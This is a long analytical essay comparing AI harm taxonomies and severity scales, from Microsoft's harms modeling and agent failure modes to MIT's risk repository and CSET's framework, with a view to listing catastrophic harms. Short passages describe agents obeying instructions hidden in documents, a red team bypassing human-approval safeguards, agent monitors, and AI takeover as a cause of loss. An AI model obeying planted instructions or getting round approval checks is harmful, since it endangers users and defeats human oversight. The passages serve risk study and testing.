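Rismani and colleagues looked for computing papers that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system follows one of eleven ethical principles, including fairness, privacy and dignity. They screened 1,618 papers, read 593 in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures. For each measure, they identified the component, attribute, hazard and harm, and noted whether the paper gave a criterion. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and resolved their disagreements. The lead author coded most of the rest and consulted the second researcher when necessary.

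The work therefore starts with measures and links them to harms. A reader can also use the dataset in reverse, by choosing a harm and checking whether anyone has a way to measure the hazards behind it.

### What researchers measure

All five types of harm have some measures, and three of them have about a quarter each.

| Harm type | Measures | Example of a measure | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 (29%) | How often users accept a system's suggestions | Users rely on the system too much |
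| Social system | 205 (26%) | How well users think they understand a model | Users cannot interpret the system |
| Allocative | 198 (25%) | Ratio of positive outcomes between groups | Some groups receive fewer benefits |
| Representational | 104 (13%) | How prominently each group appears in training images | The training data represents groups unevenly |
| Quality-of-service | 53 (7%) | The model's precision for each group | The model performs worse for some groups |

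The breakdown by sub-type is much less reassuring. All 205 social system measures concern information or the environment, and none concern cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harms. At least two-thirds of them assess transparency, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did. Among the interpersonal measures, almost half concern privacy and none concern technology-facilitated violence. The dataset therefore has no measures for someone working back from harms such as election interference or domestic abuse.

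Some of these gaps may come from how Rismani and colleagues searched the literature. They looked only at computing research, and political scientists who measure polarisation probably publish elsewhere. The review also excluded robots and other embodied systems, which leaves out many of the obvious ways AI could injure people. The researchers stopped collecting papers in February 2024 and focused on systems built for particular applications, so their analysis is less useful for today's general-purpose models.

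The split between allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms is also uncertain, because a disparity between groups can lead to all three, and the researchers chose among them according to how the original paper had framed its measure. The combined figure for the three types, about 45 per cent of the measures, is more reliable. It reflects the field's interest in fairness, the principle behind 46 per cent of all measures. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90 per cent, and seven other principles, including non-maleficence (doing no harm), share the rest.

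### The distance between measurement and harm

Most measures assess the parts of a system that computer scientists can reach most easily. About 57 per cent assess the model and 43 per cent its output, while 25 per cent assess how users interact with the output and 16 per cent the data. Some measures cover several components. Very few assess the full system, and most of those concern its energy use or emissions. DeepMind's researchers had found a similar imbalance in their 2023 review of tests for generative AI.

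Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It shows that the hazard exists, but not who reads those sentences or how they are affected. The link from hazard to harm therefore rests on plausible reasoning. Component tests are still useful for locating problems that developers can fix, but a better score is not in itself evidence that fewer people are being harmed.

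Many measures don't establish a hazard, because nobody has said what counts as a bad result. Only 213 of the 791 measures (27 per cent) had an explicit criterion, and few of those came with any discussion of the threshold. Most of the criteria concern fairness and require some form of equality between groups. Systems rarely achieve this in full, so developers use rules of thumb such as the 0.8 ratio. Criteria for transparency can be even vaguer, such as one that requires explanations to be "stable" without specifying how stable.

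Another weakness is that many of the measures are taken only once, while harms such as lost skills or declining trust develop slowly. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions throughout training and deployment.

The 137 measures that rely on people's own perceptions are the hardest to interpret, though they should be the most direct way to detect harm if harm is a lived experience. People can trust a system that serves them badly or distrust one that works well, and Rismani and colleagues often could not determine which hazards or harms the answers indicated. They advise developers neither to optimise for such ratings nor to ignore them, since a complaint may be an early sign of harm that the technical measures have missed.

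## How does Microsoft's harms modeling work?

Microsoft's harms modeling, which Koessler and Schuett cite with the date 2020, gives teams a list of harms and a procedure for looking for them. Google's researchers left product teams to decide how to look.

The head of Microsoft's Ethics & Society group introduced harms modeling in *Responsible innovation*, along with two other exercises. One is a card game in which players review a product from the viewpoint of someone it affects. The other is a "community jury", in which people the product may affect question its makers and deliberate with them. Harms modeling addressed the problem of colleagues assuming they agreed about harm and later finding out that they had meant different things by the word.

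The article presents the exercise as the ethical counterpart of threat modeling, a standard part of software development in which engineers work out which parts of a system they can trust and where an attacker could get in. The comparison makes harms modeling sound somewhat more rigorous than it is, because a team can't check its guesses about what might happen to people the way engineers can check a map of a system against the system itself. The article also describes the work as "more of an art than science".

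### From purpose to harm statements

In Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a team first defines the technology's purpose, its uses and its stakeholders. It then considers what customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could hurt them, and does the same for the other stakeholders. The questions come from value sensitive design, which takes people's values into account while a technology is still being designed.

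The stakeholders include the project's sponsors, builders and users. They can also include bystanders, other institutions, future generations and places such as historic buildings. Microsoft lists marginalised groups separately because technology often affects them in unusual or disproportionate ways. Considering this wide range of stakeholders helps a team find harms beyond those that customers complain about.

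The team then describes possible harms, preferably in a group that includes designers, engineers, researchers and business managers. Microsoft suggests four sentence templates with blanks for details such as the feature, the stakeholder and the harm. Suppose the product is an assistant for medical clinics that listens to appointments, writes up the notes and prepares prescriptions for the doctor to sign. The team might complete the templates like this:

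| Template | Completed statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If the assistant was used for recording an appointment, then the patient's brother could experience a loss of privacy, because the notes mention his drinking. |
| Unintended use | If a manager tried to use the assistant for ranking doctors by speed, then a careful doctor could experience the loss of a promotion. |
| System error | If the assistant failed to function properly when used for preparing a prescription, then a patient could experience an overdose. |
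| Misuse | A blackmailer could potentially use the assistant to cause emotional distress to patients, by threatening to publish their notes. |

The intended-use template may be the most valuable of the four, because a team that looked only for faults and attackers could easily miss the harm to the brother. He is worse off even though nothing has gone wrong with the assistant and nobody has abused it.

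The templates sort harms by cause and lead from a feature to the damage. To reason backward, a team can pick a type of harm from Microsoft's list and try to complete each template with it. Microsoft gives similar advice, suggesting that teams use the list to generate ideas for how harm could occur. But the templates only go back one step. "Failed to function properly" could mean that the assistant misheard the doctor, confused two patients or invented a number, and the template doesn't prompt the team to find out which.

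Each template also covers a single product. In the hypothetical winter blackout, the scheduler's owner could write a system-error statement that ends with people dying of cold, but the template has no blank for the cost pressure that reduced the night staff or for other companies' schedulers reacting to this one.

### The four areas of harm

Microsoft divides harms into four areas and ten types. It describes them on a companion page called "Types of harm", which John Maeda (2023) condensed for a piece of software. The examples in the table come from his version, and the names of the types come from a sample rating table in Microsoft's *Harms modeling*.

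| Area | Types of harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage; emotional or psychological distress | An automatic door does not detect a wheelchair; someone relies on a chatbot for mental health counselling |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss; economic loss | A hiring system recommends fewer people with female names; a company pays destitute people for their biometric data |
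| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss; liberty loss; privacy loss; environmental impact | A defendant cannot contest an automated prison sentence; software that tracks tasks infers an affair |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation; social detriment | Synthetic speech sways an election; people lose manual skills because they rely on instruments |

Physical injury has an obvious place in Microsoft's harms modeling, but not in Google's taxonomy. The type of harm that includes injury also mentions infrastructure, so it covers both the sixty deaths in the blackout and the failure of the grid, but the two would go in the same row and share a rating. The more detailed entries in Maeda's version don't mention infrastructure.

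Microsoft lists economic loss under denial of consequential services, next to lost opportunities. The detailed entries for economic loss are credit discrimination, unequal prices, economic exploitation and the devaluation of human expertise. None of these describes the $2 billion lost in the blackout, or money that a criminal takes from someone's bank account. Identity theft is listed under emotional or psychological injury. A team could still record such losses under the general heading of economic loss, and Microsoft encourages teams to adapt the categories and add their own. But a team that follows the detailed entries closely will think mostly of unfair treatment and much less of sudden financial damage.

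Some of the entries aren't harms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, object that a Microsoft taxonomy counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. They define a harm as damage that has already occurred, which would make it impossible to list the harms of an unreleased product. Their example holds without that definition, because a missing fail-safe causes no injury unless something else goes wrong. In ISO's terms, a missing fail-safe is a risk source. So is "overreliance on safety features", another entry under physical injury.

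*List of Harms*, an academic adaptation of Microsoft's list, uses separate columns for hazards and harms. For example, it pairs inadequate testing with injury, and social bias with five harms, from unfair allocation to stereotyping. This makes it easier to see that one cause can do several kinds of damage. But the separation isn't complete. The harm column includes "misguided trust in automation", which is better described as a reason someone might come to harm.

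### Rating the harms

The team then rates each type of harm on four factors: severity (how badly it affects someone), scale (how widely people experience it), probability (how likely it is) and frequency (how often it happens). It also rates each type's overall potential as low, moderate or high. In the sample table, emotional distress, privacy loss and manipulation are high, dignity loss and social detriment are moderate, and the other five types, including physical damage and economic loss, are low. The results help the team decide which harms to address first.

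Rating severity and scale separately makes sense because a mild harm to millions of people and the death of one person call for different responses. But Microsoft describes the method as qualitative and gives no formula for combining the factors. An overdose caused by the clinic assistant would be very severe, though each mistake might affect only one patient and such mistakes might be rare. One team could reasonably rate the overall potential for harm as high because somebody might die, while another could rate it as moderate. Unlike a numerical severity scale, the method also doesn't tie its grades to numbers of deaths or sums of money, so "high" may mean something quite different from one product to another.

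Maeda's software uses a language model to fill in the whole table. The table has five grades instead of three, from very low to very high, and an extra column for a worst-case example. The extra column could help teams notice severe harms, which an average rating tends to hide. But a team that simply accepts the model's table loses the discussion between people with different jobs, which was much of the reason for the exercise.

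### Is the guidance still current?

Microsoft still recommends harms modeling. *What's new in Azure Architecture Center* (2024) lists the harms modeling article among those the company updated in October 2024. At that time, the overview page, *Responsible innovation: a best practices toolkit*, also included the card game and the community jury. By May 2026, Microsoft had dropped both from the overview and renamed the subject "responsible engineering". It kept harms modeling as "an informal framework for product teams", with the same four areas of harm.

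Product teams also have a more formal procedure, the impact assessment described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022). It covers potential harms and preliminary ways to reduce them, and ends with a sign-off. Microsoft's training on generative AI, *Identify potential harms*, suggests using the template that accompanies the guide to document harms before ranking them. For severe risks from its most advanced models, Microsoft has a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

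Microsoft doesn't use the word "harm" consistently. The six categories in its design guidance *Types of AI harm*, current in April 2026, are overreliance and five kinds of output: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, inappropriate or unsafe, and non-transparent. Most of these are faults in what a system produces, which may or may not lead to damage. They suit a form for reporting problems, which is one purpose of the guidance, because users can often tell that an answer is incomplete but may never find out what damage it did.

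It is hard to tell how many teams have used harms modeling or whether it has prevented any harm. *Responsible innovation toolkit*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases. This is only weak evidence that few people use harms modeling, since companies have little reason to report internal exercises to a catalogue.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents

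For AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, Microsoft's AI Red Team started from failures rather than harms. The team attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues (2025) used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could go wrong and then work out what would follow. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), they drew on failures from the team's own tests, consulted groups across the company and interviewed outside developers.

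The result is a table of 27 failure modes. Sixteen are security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. The other eleven are safety failures, which typically harm users or society. Bryan and colleagues also distinguish failures that are unique to agents from those that already occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. In one of their scenarios, an organisation that hands its bookkeeping to an agent may forget how to produce its own accounts, and be unable to do so when the provider goes out of business. In another, an agent told to make a harmful compound in a laboratory goes ahead with people in the room.

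Bryan and colleagues list eight effects separately:

- agent misalignment, where the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want
- abuse of the agent's ability to act
- denial of service
- incorrect decisions
- loss of users' trust
- impact outside the intended environment
- harm to the user
- loss of knowledge

Most of these lie in the middle of the causal chain. An incorrect decision, for instance, may lead to a death or to no harm at all. "User harm" is a single category that covers everything from physical injury to psychological damage. Its definition leaves out bystanders, whom harms modeling includes.

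A reader can work back from an effect by looking for the failure modes whose entries list it. This works only in part, because the detailed entries for the 17 failures that also occur in other AI systems explain why agents make each problem worse but do not list effects. For example, the entry for hallucination, the invention of false information, lists no effects, although hallucination could clearly lead to user harm.

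The two lists have also changed at different rates. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes, all of them ways to attack or exploit an agent, after another year of testing by the red team. Some of the team's predictions had turned out to be wrong. New software for building agents had spread quickly, and agents had begun to operate ordinary graphical interfaces, which gave attackers new opportunities. The four areas of harm have stayed the same since harms modeling launched, partly because they are so broad and partly because people can be injured, impoverished or deceived in much the same ways whatever the technology.

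Harms modeling is meant to help a product team decide whom it must protect and from what. The agent taxonomy is for engineers who design agents and security staff who test them before launch, and it gives risk managers an overview. Microsoft calls it "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each failure mode, a team should determine whether the failure can occur in its system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

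The makers of the clinic assistant could use both harms modeling and the failure modes. Harms modeling would identify an overdose as something to prevent, and the failure modes would suggest how one might happen. The assistant might invent a dose, misinterpret the doctor's instructions, or obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter. The makers would also have reason to worry about relying on the doctor's signature, because human approval was the safeguard Microsoft's red team bypassed most consistently. The failure modes would be less likely to help them notice the harm to the patient's brother, who loses his privacy when the assistant works as intended.

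## Can these three taxonomies serve as models for catastrophic risk?

Researchers at DeepMind, Google and Microsoft wrote their taxonomies for ordinary products, not for catastrophes. Searching each taxonomy for Koessler and Schuett's three example harms is one way to check how well its categories apply to catastrophic risks.

| Harm | DeepMind | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial cost | No clear place: leaks, scams and lost income are in different areas | Economic loss, defined for marginalised groups; failing financial systems are a socio-economic harm | Economic loss, though the detailed entries mostly concern unfair treatment |
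| Damage to critical infrastructure | No clear place: malicious uses is the nearest area | No clear place | Physical or infrastructure damage |
| Fatalities | No clear place: a death could follow from misinformation, malicious use or unsafe reliance on a chatbot | No single place: injury is under health and well-being, with separate entries for violence and weapons of war | Physical or infrastructure damage |

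Only Microsoft's taxonomy has a place for all three. DeepMind's has no clear place for any of them, partly because it covers models that only produce text. Such a model can hardly kill anyone unless a person acts on the text, so concentrating on the text and its readers was reasonable.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Microsoft's list of stakeholders is useful for assessing catastrophic risk because it includes bystanders, institutions and future generations. The makers of a clinic assistant can probably ignore people who are not yet born, but anyone considering human extinction has to think about them, even though philosophers disagree about whether never existing harms a person.

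The attention to indirect harm is also useful for catastrophic risk. Google's researchers include damage that builds up without any single incident, and Microsoft's intended-use template covers harm that occurs even when nothing fails and nobody misbehaves. Some catastrophes could happen this way. For example, engineers in every country could slowly forget how to run a power grid by hand without anything appearing in an incident report.

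To describe catastrophes, Microsoft's sentence templates need blanks for what spreads the damage and what fails to stop it. The template for system errors has room for one feature, one use and one stakeholder. A version for catastrophes might read: "If the drug-ordering software in most of a country's hospitals failed in the same week, then patients everywhere could run out of insulin, because no hospital still kept its own stock." The original has no equivalent of the final clause or of "most of a country's hospitals", which distinguishes this failure from a local problem at one hospital.

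All three taxonomies lack a severity scale. A company could add one without changing the categories, but some of the categories fit catastrophic risks poorly. Three of Google's five types of harm (representational, allocative and quality-of-service) are inequalities between groups, so a pandemic that killed people of every group at the same rate would not count as any of them, however many people died.

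Mixing causes with harms also matters more for catastrophes. With everyday harms, analysts can check a list against incident records and notice that it omits a common cause. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so the headings have more influence on which causes people consider. An analyst who finds mass death only under "malicious uses" will think of terrorists and may overlook accidents.

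### Taking the causes out of the list

*The AI risk repository*, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest attempt to sort AI risks by both cause and effect. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them with two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven areas, from discrimination to AI system failures.

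The Domain Taxonomy is described in one place as sorting risks by their effects and in another as a catalogue of "hazards and harms". The second description is more accurate. One sub-domain covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which are sources of risk. Another, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", names two causes together with their effect. Because that sub-domain belongs to the domain for malicious actors, an accident that killed as many people would have to be classified elsewhere.

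The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by entity, intention and timing, which makes it hard to apply to a harm with no stated cause. The researchers could not code "damage to political and economic institutions", for example, because the description was too broad and did not include a cause. A harm-first analysis would start from an entry like this one and look for the causes.

Gipiškis and colleagues object to this mixing and keep harms and risk sources in separate schemes. Their taxonomy of harms is meant to leave out causal factors. It has four groups of direct harms, which come from what AI systems produce or do, and a fifth group for side effects of building and running them.

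| Group | Examples of entries |
|---|---|
| System and operational harms | Cyberattacks, financial markets, critical infrastructure, transport, autonomous weapons |
| Content safety harms | Violence and extremism, hate, self-harm, dangerous content such as information about biological weapons |
| Societal harms | Political usage, economic harm, fraud, deepfakes |
| Legal and rights-related harms | Discrimination, loss of privacy, criminal activities |
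| Negative externalities | Exploited labour, energy use, inequality, conflict between states |

The second scheme describes risk sources along five dimensions:

- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or partly intentional.
- **Entity:** a human, an AI system or a combination.
- **Failure dynamics:** an isolated failure, or one that comes from the way parts of a system interact.
- **Technical attributes:** something the AI can do, or something it does badly.
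- **Stage:** before or after deployment.

The invented winter blackout shows the advantage of having separate schemes for harms and sources. Its harm belongs under critical infrastructure. Its source was unintentional, involved both people and an AI scheduler, combined several interacting weaknesses, and included a technical inadequacy present before deployment. If a terrorist had used an AI model to cut the same power lines, almost the entire classification of the source would change, but the harm would still belong under critical infrastructure.

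Some of the entries under "harms" are causes. One test is whether anyone would be worse off if the chain of events stopped there. Autonomous weapons stored in a warehouse have not killed anyone, so they are a risk source. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Gipiškis and colleagues count damaging events as harms, which includes an attack that shuts down a hospital. But an attack that the hospital blocks may do no damage, and even a successful one matters because of consequences such as cancelled operations, stolen records and perhaps deaths.

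This taxonomy has no separate entry for deaths. Someone looking for ways that AI could kill people would have to search under weapons, transport, infrastructure, self-harm and dangerous content. Gipiškis and colleagues took most of their direct harms from two existing lists, which may explain why some causes remain among the harms. An analyst could fix this fairly easily by replacing each cause with the loss that makes people worry about it. "Autonomous weapons" would become deaths and injuries, and "cyberattacks" would become lost data and interrupted services. A table of harms by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, already has an entry for "bodily injury or death".

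### Three labels instead of two

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities have separated causes from harms in more detail, for AI agents. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a model that monitors agents for unsafe behaviour. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, describe a set of 1,000 simulated agent runs for testing such monitors. Both projects use the same taxonomy, in which every unsafe run gets one label for each of three questions:

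- **Risk source:** where did the danger come from? There are eight options, including a malicious user and a corrupted tool.
- **Failure mode:** what did the agent do wrong? There are 14 options, including acting without confirmation and choosing an unsafe tool.
- **Real-world harm:** what damage followed? There are ten options, including financial harm, physical harm, and harm to public services and infrastructure.

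In one run, the source is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads. The failure is that the agent skips a check and posts an unverified summary in an online chat. The harm falls on the people who believe the summary.

All three of Koessler and Schuett's examples fit clearly among the ten harms. The middle label also lets analysts classify events that are neither an origin nor a final loss, which they would have to count as one or the other in a two-part scheme.

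It can still be hard to tell whether something is a source of risk, an agent behaviour or a harm. *AgentDoG* criticises older taxonomies for listing prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) alongside unauthorised access, because only the first is a source. But its introduction treats unauthorised access as a real-world harm, and a later passage treats it as agent behaviour. One of the ten harms, harm to "security and system integrity", includes making a system more vulnerable to attack, which is also a risk source for whatever an attacker does next.

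The human review of ATBench provides similar evidence. Li and colleagues had software generate the runs to fit labels chosen in advance, and then had people review every one. The reviewers changed the overall verdict of safe or unsafe in five cases, but they made 165 corrections to the detailed labels on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs. This suggests that people agree more easily on whether a run was unsafe than on what kind of harm it did. It doesn't prove that the categories are unclear, because some of the errors may have come from software that did not follow its instructions.

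The rule of one label per question works badly for catastrophes. Annotators choose the harm most central to the main chain of events, which keeps the statistics simple. For the winter blackout, they would have to choose among sixty deaths, $2 billion in losses and a broken grid.

### Harm that hasn't happened yet

Almost everything on a list of catastrophic harms has never happened, so the list needs a definition of harm that includes events that have not occurred. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) provides one. It is based on about 100 incidents that annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied over a year. CSET has since applied the framework to more than 200 incidents, according to its later publication, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

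Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it did not occur but reasonably could have. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss, the most serious kind of harm issue. If the crossing is empty, the failure is still a harm issue because the same fault could injure someone later.

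In these terms, every catastrophe on an AI company's list is a harm issue. The distinction lets the company list harms before they occur, but it doesn't settle which ones belong on the list. A harm issue requires a "reasonable probability" of harm, and people disagree about that probability for unprecedented events.

The framework also divides harms into tangible ones, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible ones. The suggested tangible categories are bodily harm, lost money, and damage to physical things, including infrastructure and nature. They cover Koessler and Schuett's three examples almost exactly. The intangible categories include bias, loss of privacy, and harm to human rights or democratic norms. They also include "detrimental content", which is a cause of harm, so this framework also mixes causes with harms to some extent.

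CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and least about intangible harms. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the referee or the fans were harmed. When Hoffmann and Frase applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, they stopped trying to separate intangible harms that had occurred from those that might.

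This could be a problem for a catastrophe such as a permanent dictatorship, where most of the loss is intangible, but I suspect the problem is smaller at that scale.

Annotators who disagree about a referee's feelings would probably agree on whether a country had lost its elections and its courts. It is harder to recognise such a loss early enough to reverse it.

The framework also requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi does not meet this requirement, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers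 as pedestrians.

Some catastrophes could fail the test even though AI was heavily involved. If ten companies' AI schedulers react to one another and bring down a power grid, removing any single scheduler might not have prevented the collapse. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a structural risk. To include such risks, an analyst has to apply the test to all ten schedulers together.

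### Permanence and spread

Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harm to later work. Two other schemes address the related questions of whether a harm can be undone and how local damage becomes global.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a list of 66 kinds of harm in eleven categories. Six of the categories concern individuals, and five concern society, technology and the natural world. The list is unusually thorough on infrastructure, with separate entries for energy, transport, communications, water and sanitation, buildings, and public safety. But it has no separate entry for death, and it counts fraud and exposure to cyberattacks as harms.

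For catastrophes, the details Khan and Prithula record alongside the type of harm are more useful than the type itself. They classify the victims, which may be living or dead people, institutions, ecosystems, or abstract things such as democratic norms. They also consider how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. This matters because a recession and the permanent collapse of civilisation both cost a great deal of money, but people recover from recessions.

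Their ranking of the eleven categories by irreversibility is less convincing. Environmental harm comes first, which is plausible because extinct species don't return. But infrastructure damage comes second, ahead of physical and medical harm, which can include death, even though engineers can rebuild a bridge. Their reason is that loss of life can make infrastructure damage irreversible, but this counts the deaths as part of the infrastructure damage. A ranking can easily go wrong in this way when one harm on the list can cause another.

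*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) handles that relationship better. Its typology describes each catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it. For example, if nobody has the technology to deflect an asteroid, its impact might raise dust that spreads through the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins the global food system.

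Avin and colleagues define a critical system as one that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort these systems into seven groups, ranging from physical and biogeochemical systems, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and the technology that societies depend on. The definition provides a rule for deciding which intermediate harms deserve a top-level category, which Koessler and Schuett's examples lack. The food system qualifies because billions of people would die without it, but a video-streaming service doesn't, however many people use it.

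Starting from the damaged system also reveals remedies that work for several risks. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have very different causes, but all three could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than people studying each threat separately would give them. They add that a remedy for several risks is not automatically a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk still matter. This is probably the best available example of how a harm-first approach can help with catastrophic risks, although it has little to do with AI.

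The second part of the typology, spread, explains how a local harm becomes catastrophic. A regional crop failure, for example, threatens humanity only if something carries its effects further. Avin and colleagues distinguish spread through natural systems such as air and ocean currents, through replicators such as viruses and computer worms, and through networks that people have built, such as air travel and the internet. The last two are the most obvious routes for AI, because a company can put the same model into thousands of organisations at once.

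Koessler and Schuett's example of AI and the food supply uses all three parts. The critical system is the food chain, the damage spreads digitally, and people fail to prevent it because they trust machines too much, which is known as automation bias. For instance, wholesalers in many countries might let similar AI systems decide what to order and where to send it. After some good years, they might dismiss the planners who used to do this and reduce their reserves. A shared error could then misdirect deliveries everywhere, and few people would remember how to arrange them by telephone.

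The scenario came from combining categories; a list of harms alone would have produced only "famine". The scenario is still only a possibility, and whether it could kill millions depends on facts about food reserves and substitutes that no taxonomy contains.

### A short list for catastrophes

None of these schemes is ready to use unchanged, but together they supply most of what a company would need to make its own list. The table shows one possible version.

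| Category | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death and injury | People killed or seriously hurt, by any cause | Koessler and Schuett's fatalities; physical harm in Hoffmann and Frase; the entry for death in SCSP's table |
| Economic ruin | Money, property and livelihoods lost | Koessler and Schuett's financial cost; financial loss in Hoffmann and Frase; Google's entry for failing financial systems |
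| Breakdown of critical systems | Food, water, power, health care or communications out of action | Critical systems in Avin and colleagues; the infrastructure entries in Khan and Prithula; public services in *AgentDoG* |
| Lasting environmental damage | Ecosystems or a climate that cannot recover for generations | Ecological and biogeochemical systems in Avin and colleagues; irreversible harm in Khan and Prithula |
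| Lasting loss of self-government | People unable to choose their rulers or control their institutions | Google's political and civic harms; Microsoft's erosion of democratic structures; democratic norms in Hoffmann and Frase |

Only the third category deliberately names a step on the way to other losses. It is included because many causes lead to those losses through this step, and because people can protect a power grid or a food supply without knowing which cause will come first. An analyst would avoid double counting by recording the deaths from a famine in the first category and the failure of the food supply in the third.

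The list leaves out cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and misinformation because each is a way of causing one of the five harms. It leaves out AI takeover for the same reason, which is more controversial because many researchers consider takeover the central catastrophic risk. In a takeover, people would lose their lives, their self-government or both, and the list already includes both losses. Treating takeover as a cause also makes it easier to notice that a small group of humans with powerful AI systems could inflict the same losses.

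Extinction belongs in the first row, but a count of deaths understates how bad it is. If an event kills 99 per cent of people, the survivors might rebuild, which is impossible if everyone dies. A company using this list would therefore have to record whether recovery is possible as well as how many people die.

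## How much death, cost or damage counts as catastrophic?

A list of harms needs a severity scale for each category to separate catastrophes from other losses. Without these scales, an accident that kills one person belongs in the same category as a pandemic that kills ten million.

The choice of scale also changes what the analyst looks for. An analyst asking what could kill 60 people in a cold region may well think of a badly trained grid scheduler, while one asking what could kill a million will think mostly of things that spread, such as a virus, a famine or a war.

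### MIT's severity scale

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Simon Mylius used a language model to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database into the risk domains of *The AI risk repository*. Those domains are types of risk, with no place to record deaths, lost money or damaged property, so he added ten harm categories based on CSET's framework, each with five levels.

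MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes a version of the scale. Three of its ten columns match Koessler and Schuett's examples of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most a brief, local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million |
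| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Collapse of regional or national infrastructure | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Collapse across a continent or the world | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

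The levels for physical harm are very uneven. "Severe" covers about a hundred deaths to a million, so a factory explosion that kills 150 people gets the same rating as a war that kills 900,000. The top level includes both a million deaths and human extinction, which would kill about eight thousand times as many people. A company that worries about extinction in particular would need to add a sixth level.

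The levels for infrastructure damage have no numerical thresholds and depend mainly on the size of the area affected. A national power cut could get the same rating whether it lasts an hour or all winter, unless the rater decides that an hour is too short to count as a collapse. Most of the other columns are also defined in words. In the democratic norms column, for example, an authoritarian takeover counts as severe, and one that nobody can reverse ("authoritarian lock-in") counts as catastrophic.

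When researchers adapted the scale for a survey, they first set the lower limit of the catastrophic level at $10 billion. Pilot tests showed that this was too low, because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the limit to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level where it was, so a loss of $50 billion has no rating.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* now covers about 1,600 reported incidents. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories, with psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse added. The tracker rates each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

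A language model still assigns the ratings. In Mylius's early spot checks, the model may have rated about 20 per cent of incidents one or two levels away from a human's rating, mostly in categories that depend on verbal descriptions. The tracker's developers now report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. That is good enough for spotting trends, but a one-level error can put an incident with fifty deaths at the same level as one with half a million.

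### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the survey that raised the financial limit, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them how likely each of the 24 types of risk in *The AI risk repository* was to reach each level. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

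Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, they used the highest level. They rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no further protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

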